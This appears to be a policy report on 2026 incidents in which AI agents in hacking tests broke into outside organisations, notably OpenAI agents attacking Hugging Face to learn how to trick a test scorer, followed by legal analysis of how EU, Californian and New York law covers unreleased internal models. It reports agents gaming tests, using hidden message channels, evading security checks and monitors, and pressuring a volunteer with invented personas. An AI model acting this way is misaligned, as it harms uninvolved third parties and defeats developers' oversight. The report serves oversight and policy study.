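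The agents were still trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems, and 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed with one another came from that group. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organisations told Fortune the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The intrusion gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check that worried them.

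OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and agents accessing the internet without permission. On Saturday 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report.

A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and made repairs. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by the next day.

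The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had worked out that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but it did not know which model or whose. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, and published its full account on 26 August.

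Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained working credentials and some internal data. METR and Redwood counted about 700 agents that took part. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

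OpenAI's agents harmed OpenAI as well, reading 956 secrets stored on its systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and gaining administrator control over part of its cloud computing. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at another service, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

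The damage was modest for several hundred agents with days of access, partly because they were seeking a test scorer. Agents with the same access and a different aim could have done far more damage.

### How OpenAI's test environment failed

OpenAI had tested the environment only against failures it knew about. It had not expected undiscovered flaws, or agents working on separate problems to share what they found.

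Some agents refused to take part. One read the others' messages and called the activity "clearly unethical". These refusals are encouraging, but they did not stop the other agents. When hundreds of copies of a model are running, a barrier that relies on good behaviour works only if all of them behave well.

Part of the research model's training took place in May and June, when agents in training were already finding ways to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI found that in one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts and sometimes earned rewards for it. The company thinks this may have made the July behaviour more likely. On 25 July it stopped all work with the research model and models derived from it. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family that it had not identified at first.

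These derived models are the closest thing in the incident to a model training its successor. OpenAI has not shown that they inherited the bad habits, but it evidently thought the risk was serious enough to stop the models. Agents had also left material on OpenAI's systems, and on 19 July a different internal model found some of it and used it to regain administrator access.

### Cases at Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute

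OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models got out through an internet connection that a configuration mistake had left open, rather than by forcing their way out. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

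In one case Claude Opus 4.7 obtained several hundred rows of a company's data. In another Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

In July Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It changed its mind after a longer investigation, which also found a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic's later assessment is that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Its audits before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe.

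An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, and in July the company took some comfort from that. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the same episode, it usually kept attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. The contractor Irregular accidentally gave a Meta model internet access during a test, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular also built the environments in all four Anthropic cases. Both developers' containment failures therefore happened at the same contractor, and a regulator that inspected only the developers' own premises could have missed them.

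Meta published less than the others. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked the company when it first detected the activity and whether anyone was watching the test as it ran.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a different kind of incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access to see what they could do under realistic conditions, so nothing escaped. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people online to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

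AISI's machines kept the agents away from its other systems. But on the internet, little protected strangers except the model's restraint and their own caution. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and admits it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It now advises that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

There are other cases like these. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two outside testing partners had seen its models exceed the limits of their tests.

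### Were the tests doing their job?

One could reply that tests are meant to reveal such behaviour. AISI describes the behaviour in its July test as the kind it exists to uncover. Without such tests, criminals might be the first to find out what a model can do. OpenAI also found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test.

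The incidents also led to changes at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic set stricter conditions for outside testing partners, and AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access.

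The reply fits AISI's case best, because its own security monitoring raised the alarm and staff stopped every run within an hour. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because ExploitGym measures hacking skill, not whether a model will attack a bystander. OpenAI learned that a model would do so from an intrusion into a company that had never agreed to take part. The intrusion was still an accident, even though OpenAI learned from it, just as it would be an accident if a car in a crash test went through the laboratory wall and hit someone in the street.

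People also learn nothing from a test until someone looks at the results. Anthropic's records contained evidence of a break-in for about seven months before anyone found it.

OpenAI had already tried tighter controls once. On 5 and 6 July it repaired the flaws it knew about, but the agents found others within two days of the tests restarting. The later changes go much further, but some rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors with hindsight.

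Anthropic found that one type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation also persuaded the monitor. Such a monitor is not fully independent of the model it watches. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the chain of thought of its newer Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Anthropic reports better results from monitors that block actions as they happen.

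### Noticing and stopping

A company that relies on itself to contain a model has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and stop. The dates show how long testers took to realise that a model had acted against outsiders.

| Case | Activity began | Testers realised | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | 24 July | About three months |
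| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | About seven months |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

OpenAI's delay might have been longer if Hugging Face had been less watchful. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, and the two companies could match the credentials and addresses each had found. The agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, not the attack on Hugging Face, triggered the alert on 19 July. It is hard to say when OpenAI would have found out without that activity.

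Noticing early did not help much, because OpenAI carried on. The break-in came about six weeks after the late May sightings and two weeks after the June alert. The leaders who handled the damage on 5 July did not know about the agents' message channel or did not grasp its importance, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says they "should have".

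The on-call staff should not be blamed too harshly. They saw hacking during a hacking test, which is a fairly good reason to think that nothing is wrong. Because hacking is expected in such a test, the decision to stop should not depend on the judgement of one weekend shift. A rule fixed in advance, for instance that any unapproved internet access ends the test, would have applied in May. Such a rule would slow the company down, and the people who would have to write it also want the results.

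OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of understanding what had happened, but it was slower to report another incident. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and OpenAI told the responsible agency twelve weeks later, on 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual records.

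In another case, OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months using a little-used German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests, and made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. No American law required OpenAI to disclose this one, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, it is doubtful that European reporting duties cover a model that was never on the market.

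Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September that calls for internal controls and outside audits. An audit of the Hugging Face incident would need to cover the weeks before it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the late May sightings and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The main public account of the decisions made in those weeks is still OpenAI's own.

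## What current law says about AI used only inside its developer

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI, but legislators wrote them mostly with released models in mind. This section applies each law to one unreleased model to show how far the laws cover AI used only inside its developer.

Suppose a company based in San Francisco, with research teams in New York and Paris, finishes training a frontier model in January 2027. Until the end of June, several hundred of its staff use the model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for a successor. The company never releases the model, and nothing visibly goes wrong. Six months is realistic, since *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for that long before releasing it.

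### The EU AI Act

The AI Act treats a model differently from the system built around it. It covers a system once a company places it on the market or puts it into service in the EU, but a general-purpose model only once a company places it on the market. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". When the Paris team first opens the company's in-house research tool, the company therefore seems to have put a system into service, even though nobody has bought the tool.

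That alone would not achieve much, because the Act's heaviest duties for AI systems concern sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. The most relevant duties are in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These duties apply to an unreleased model only if a company can place a model on the market without releasing it.

Matteo Pistillo argues in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that it can. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, announced a first version of his analysis in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), and he revised it in May 2026. His most persuasive argument relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble:

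1. To do research, a model needs tools, permissions and access to the company's code, so the company builds it into a system.
2. The company puts that system into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, a model that a company builds into its own system and puts into service "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. The duties for models therefore apply, although no customer has seen the model.

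Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover an in-house system built on a narrow, fairly weak model but not one built on the company's most capable model.

There are good arguments against Pistillo's view. "Placing on the market" is a strange way to describe giving a tool to one's own staff. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. The strongest argument comes from another sentence of Recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. It exempts a company from the model duties when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

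According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the European Commission's guidelines apply this exception by counting internal use as placing a model on the market if the internal processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites the same guidelines to support his argument, but quotes only the words "used for internal processes", which makes their example look broader than it is.

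Whether the law covers the January model depends largely on the word "essential". If the model writes much of the code for a successor that the company plans to sell, its work looks essential to a product. The company could reply that its engineers would have written the same code without it, only more slowly. The company might also not know in January whether the research will lead to a product. The law probably covers heavy use in building a commercial successor, but this reading is untested.

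### The two research exemptions

One of the Act's two research exemptions, Article 2(6), applies to models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The January model does research all day, so the company might try to rely on this exemption. But Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the system is in service. Kwon and Casper agree with Pistillo that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify as scientific research.

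Since the Act doesn't define either kind of research, Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, work is scientific if it happens under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented if it aims to develop a product or improve production. By analogy, the Act would exempt a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, but not a model that helps its developer use its chips more efficiently.

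The analogy is helpful but imperfect. Some pure science is enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN, so scale can't be decisive. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a theoretical result from one year can become the design of a commercial model the next. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work, and a company could argue that the AI Act should treat it the same way.

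Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. This covers at least some, and possibly all, of the work before January. The exemption ends when staff start to rely on the model, but that moment can be hard to identify. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use" during late training.

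Whether the Act applies also depends on where the model is used. The January model is covered because the Paris team has access to it. If the company cut off that team and kept the model's output out of Europe, the Act would probably not apply. This would be the same kind of displacement as Uber's move to Arizona, but much easier, because the company would only have to change some account permissions.

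### What the company would owe in Europe

If the Act covers the January model, the company must tell the Commission within two weeks of discovering that the model meets the threshold for systemic risk, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2025). Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay".

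Developers may sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. A signatory gives the AI Office a general safety framework and, for each model it places on the market, a detailed report that covers how the model has helped to develop other models. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see the framework. But if Pistillo is right about Recital 97, the January model counts as placed on the market, so it seems the company would have to submit the detailed report as well.

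According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and the duties to apply from then on. A company must therefore manage risks early for a model that the Act covers, but this does not settle the dispute over whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company.

Eliška Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that unreleased models may still fall under the Act, so companies cannot assume that what they keep in-house is out of scope. The legal site Lawfare published the piece after the Hugging Face incident. Her claim is modest and seems right, but a warning about legal risk is less useful to a regulator than a clear duty.

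### California's SB 53

California's law mentions internal use expressly, so nobody has to argue from a preamble. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The hypothetical company is one of them. For the January model, it would owe the following:

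- Before staff use the model extensively: a review of its risk assessments and safeguards under its published safety framework. The framework must address the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes.
- Every three months: a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
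- Within 15 days of a "critical safety incident": a report to the same office, which must state whether the incident involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has only 24 hours to tell the authorities.

The company would never have to publish a transparency report on the model. SB 53 requires one only when a developer "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party.

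A developer may replace the three-month deadline with "another reasonable schedule", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). If the company chose to report every six months, the state might first hear about the January model when staff had nearly finished with it.

SB 53 also does not define what it means for staff to use a model "extensively". Several hundred people working with it for six months would surely count. It is less clear whether ten researchers running 50,000 copies of the model day and night would count, since this is a small trial by number of users but could be the company's biggest project by amount of work. The developer makes the first judgement, and no regulator has to approve it.

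SB 53 was stricter before legislators amended it. An analysis by the California Assembly records that they replaced public disclosure of assessments of internal models with confidential summaries. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The last change matters for testing because a contractor, Irregular, built the environments from which models escaped at both Anthropic and Meta. Its staff might have been the first to notice the open connection, but SB 53 would not have protected them for reporting it.

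SB 53 protects a developer's employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them monthly on the investigation.

California is still working out how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists basic choices the state faces, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report supports SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and the government checks their claims about them. It also argues that California needs a stronger system for testing those claims and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

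### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it very similar to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the January model would be among the first it covers.

The company would owe New York much the same review before extensive use and the same regular summaries of risk from internal use. RAISE does not define "extensively" either. Kwon and Casper identify three main differences from SB 53:

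- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days.
- A large developer must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years.
- RAISE has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers.

With registration, officials will know which companies to ask. But the register lists developers, not their internal models, so New York could know the company's name and address without knowing that the January model exists.

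RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It covers the January model because the company has a team there, but it might not cover a model from a rival with no staff or computers in the state.

Other states are moving in the same direction. *Trust but Verify* mentions a similar framework in Illinois, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. It also notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, so these laws may not last in their present form.

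### Two bills in Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Two bills show how Congress might treat internal models, and each has a significant gap.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI for dangers such as scheming and loss of human control. Anyone who develops advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill might well cover the developer of the January model, if research for a commercial successor counts as use in commerce.

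But the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", and its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying. The ban would not affect a company that never meant to release the January model. Kwon and Casper observe that such a company could run a highly capable internal model for years without taking part as required, and that officials might find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

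The AI Kill Switch Act came later. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI named its models as the Hugging Face intruders. Large developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They would also have to report certain events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*:

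- ten or more deaths
- $100 million in damage
- a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring
- a loss-of-control scenario.

The duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The exclusion is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour all the time, and a department that received a report of every case would soon stop reading them.

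The exclusion would not apply to the January model, because it is doing work rather than being tested. If it hid its actions from the company's monitors in April, the company would have to report that, but it might not have to if the model did the same thing during an evaluation. This difference makes sense while a test stays contained. Once a model gets out and affects strangers, it is hard to see why it should matter to them that the model was being tested. The exclusion could be limited to behaviour that stays inside the test.

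### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, RAISE and the Risk Evaluation Act as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps that recur in different forms.

The first is unclear scope. It is uncertain whether European law applies to an internal model at all, when use becomes extensive under the California and New York laws, and what effect the duties in the Risk Evaluation Act have if the company never deploys the model.

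Second, companies assess models at fixed moments, although the models keep changing. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, before staff begin to use it. In February it trains the model further on its own code. In March it lets the model launch training runs, and in April it splits the model into five versions for different teams. By May, the January assessment no longer describes the models that staff are using.

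The EU Code handles this better than a fixed schedule would, because it requires a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, for example when it gains new tools. But the developer decides whether a change is material. SB 53 and RAISE similarly let developers write their own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. A company could honestly judge each change to the January model to be minor, even if together the changes turned a coding assistant into something that can train its own successor.

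Kwon and Casper suggest that internal models may change faster than released ones because no customer needs a stable version. That is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and developers also update released models. The clearer difference is that customers complain when a released model starts behaving oddly.

The third gap is missing information. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under its rules, then demands documents and checks compliance. To show that its rules cover an internal model, it needs to know how the model was trained and is used, but it may have no power to demand that information until it has shown that the rules apply. The unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, which was on no register, posed a similar problem.

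Officials may learn little from the information they do receive. California and New York will receive summaries, not test results or logs, and neither state's law gives officials an independent way to check a summary's accuracy. If the company described the January model's risks as low, officials would have little to compare that description with.

These gaps need different remedies. Legislators could easily define "extensively", perhaps by setting a threshold for the computing power a model uses in-house. It is much harder to decide when a constantly changing model has become a different one, and a clearer definition of deployment would not help.

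### Which laws reached the Hugging Face incident

None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report what the unreleased model did in the July 2026 incident.

SB 53 was in force, and OpenAI is a Californian company. But the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain this. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it includes:

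- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve certain kinds of conduct. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face incident matched both kinds of conduct, but nobody was hurt and the harm was far below the law's threshold.

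The deception category was the closest fit. The Next Web reported that METR and Redwood found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. The state evidently did not think this demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe, though one could argue that several hundred agents doing it together did, even if they were only targeting a test scorer.

This exemption was partly deliberate. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. Eight of California's members of Congress had opposed that bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Wiener told Pho that the veto was a mistake. SB 1047 might have covered the incident, but it would not necessarily have prevented it.

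SB 53's other duties may have applied. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own safety framework, even if no one is harmed. But the duty to review risks before extensive internal use may not have covered the research model, because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it. The word "extensively" is poorly suited to a model with few users and a great many agents.

The Next Web doubted that Europe's reporting duty applied, because the main model had never been on the market. Recital 97 may support applying it anyway, but the argument is weaker here than for the January model, which hundreds of staff relied on for real work. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model enters service. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part, so OpenAI may have owed the AI Office a report on Sol's role even if it owed none for the main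 model.

RAISE had not yet taken effect. Its 72-hour deadline would have been much shorter than California's, but that makes no difference if the event is not reportable.

The AI Kill Switch Act was only a bill, though its sponsors named the incident as an example of the danger. Its reporting duty might not have covered the incident, because it excludes structured tests and the agents were taking one. A lawyer could still argue that a break-in on another company's servers falls outside the test, even if it began there. The sponsors probably did not write the exclusion with this case in mind, because the draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had announced anything.

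### What the state attorneys general did

Because the AI laws offered so little, state attorneys general turned to older ones. By 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI identified its agents, 15 of them had sent the company a letter telling it to preserve all its records of the breach. Those records included notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hack until it showed that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

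The letter made a demand without a court order. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued the first subpoena on 24 August, asking for all potentially relevant documents and data. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced that the investigation would examine whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. Marshall called the incident an "AI lab leak".

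California followed at the end of September, when the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in a formal investigation of the incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta said companies have a moral and legal responsibility to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quoted the statement and mentioned reports of a wider inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency.

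Bonta sued OpenAI in November, blaming the hack on the company's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety, developed models that could put the public at risk, and is a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the community's safety or comfort. States have sued polluters and opioid makers on the same ground.

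A deception claim concerns what a company told the public, and a nuisance claim concerns the effect on other people, so neither depends on whether OpenAI released the model. In this respect they resemble the pollution rules that applied to the Boring Company's tunnels when its waste entered the sewers.

Some officials still described the model as if it were a released product. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* stated that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI never released the model, which is why the AI laws were so hard to apply to it. The distinction matters in a consumer protection case because OpenAI could argue that a model no consumer could buy or use did not deceive any consumer. The states would then have to rely on what the company had said about its safety practices in general.

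These older laws also mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and it is uncertain whether a court will accept that an AI test can be a public nuisance. They would do nothing about the January model, because no outsider has been harmed and no official has a reason to send a subpoena. A developer that made few public promises about safety would be harder to sue for deception, which could discourage companies from making any.

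Still, the attorneys general obtained more than the AI laws provided. A subpoena can reach internal messages and logs, while SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement" even when an incident qualifies. If the California case goes to trial, it may produce the fullest public record of the weeks before the break-in.

### The laws compared

The table applies each law to the hypothetical January model and to the research model that did most of the work at Hugging Face.

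| Law | Duties for the January model | Main uncertainty | The Hugging Face research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | If covered: notify the Commission within two weeks, manage risks, report serious incidents without undue delay | Whether in-house research is "essential" to a product | Doubtful, since it was in a test and never on the market |
| California SB 53 | Review before extensive use, summaries every three months or on another schedule, incident reports in 15 days | What "extensively" means | In force, but the state found the incident below the reporting threshold |
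| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration and incident reports in 72 hours | What "extensively" means | Not yet in force |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Hand over code, data and weights on request | Whether in-house research is use "in commerce", and how to enforce the duty without a release | Not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Be able to shut the model down, report listed events outside testing | Whether an escape from a test counts as testing | Not law, and its testing exclusion might have applied |
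| State consumer protection and nuisance law | None specific to AI | Whether courts will apply it to AI testing | Subpoenas from Alabama and California, and a Californian lawsuit |

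## How outsiders get to see inside: inspectors, embedded evaluators and reports

From January 2027, officials in California and New York will receive developers' own summaries of the risks from internal models, but will have little to check them against. The attorneys general who pursued OpenAI could demand logs and messages, but only after its agents had broken into another company. To learn what happens in a closed space before any harm spreads beyond it, outsiders need a right to enter, an invitation, or a source who works there.

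### When a government inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), Norman See had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a routine citywide check. The inspector had no warrant and no particular reason to suspect a violation. Seattle prosecuted See for refusing, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. In a companion case the same day, the Court made inspection warrants fairly easy to get. An inspector doesn't need to suspect anyone, as long as the inspection follows reasonable standards, such as the time since the last inspection.

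*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) began when an inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, visited a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. A statute allowed inspections without a warrant, but the owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let him in without one. The Supreme Court sided with Barlow. It added that OSHA could get a warrant by showing that it had picked the firm under a neutral plan, and that a judge could issue the warrant without telling the firm, so inspections could still be a surprise.

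*New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard that police had inspected without a warrant, finding stolen vehicles and parts. The Court allowed this because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners expect the government to look in. In such an industry, an inspection without a warrant is reasonable on three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind the rules it is enforcing.
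2. The rules would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants.
3. The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

Los Angeles had made it a crime for a hotel to refuse to show police its guest register on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck this down because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The Court also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

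### The same cases at an AI laboratory

No court has yet applied these cases to an AI developer, so what follows is analysis. Under *See*, a developer could turn away an official without a warrant, and a state could not punish it for refusing. But the justices in *See* said they were not questioning licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or sells a product. A legislature that required a licence to train very large models could probably make inspection a condition of the licence.

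*Barlow's* would allow surprise visits without a licence. A statute could require officials to visit every developer above a certain amount of computing power, in random order. A judge could then issue each warrant without any sign of wrongdoing.

The *Burger* exception probably does not cover AI developers for now, because California and New York mostly ask them to write their own safety rules and follow them, which is far less than the detailed regulation of a mine or a gun shop. The industry's newness would matter less. In a 1981 case about a quarry, the Court remarked that a new industry such as nuclear power could qualify because of its dangers. In *Patel*, it likewise contrasted hotels with businesses that pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Some developers would have difficulty denying that they pose such a risk. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors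 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Even so, a statute that let officials inspect AI companies "as needed" would fail the third condition, because it would have to specify which systems they could inspect and during what hours.

*Patel* may matter most in practice, because the evidence at an AI company is in logs, permissions and test results, which an inspector can't see by walking round the office. A company could contest a demand for those records for weeks while the model kept running. However, the Court said that police who suspect tampering may guard a hotel's register until the hearing. The equivalent for a developer would be an order to preserve its logs.

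All these cases restrain only the government. A private evaluator needs nothing more than the company's consent, but a company can usually withdraw consent.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They are federal employees, usually at least two per site, and the NRC reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. A federal rule, 10 C.F.R. 50.70, requires the owner to give them free office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors report to the NRC, which publishes most of their reports. They cannot shut down a reactor themselves, but the commission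 can order the owner to do so immediately.

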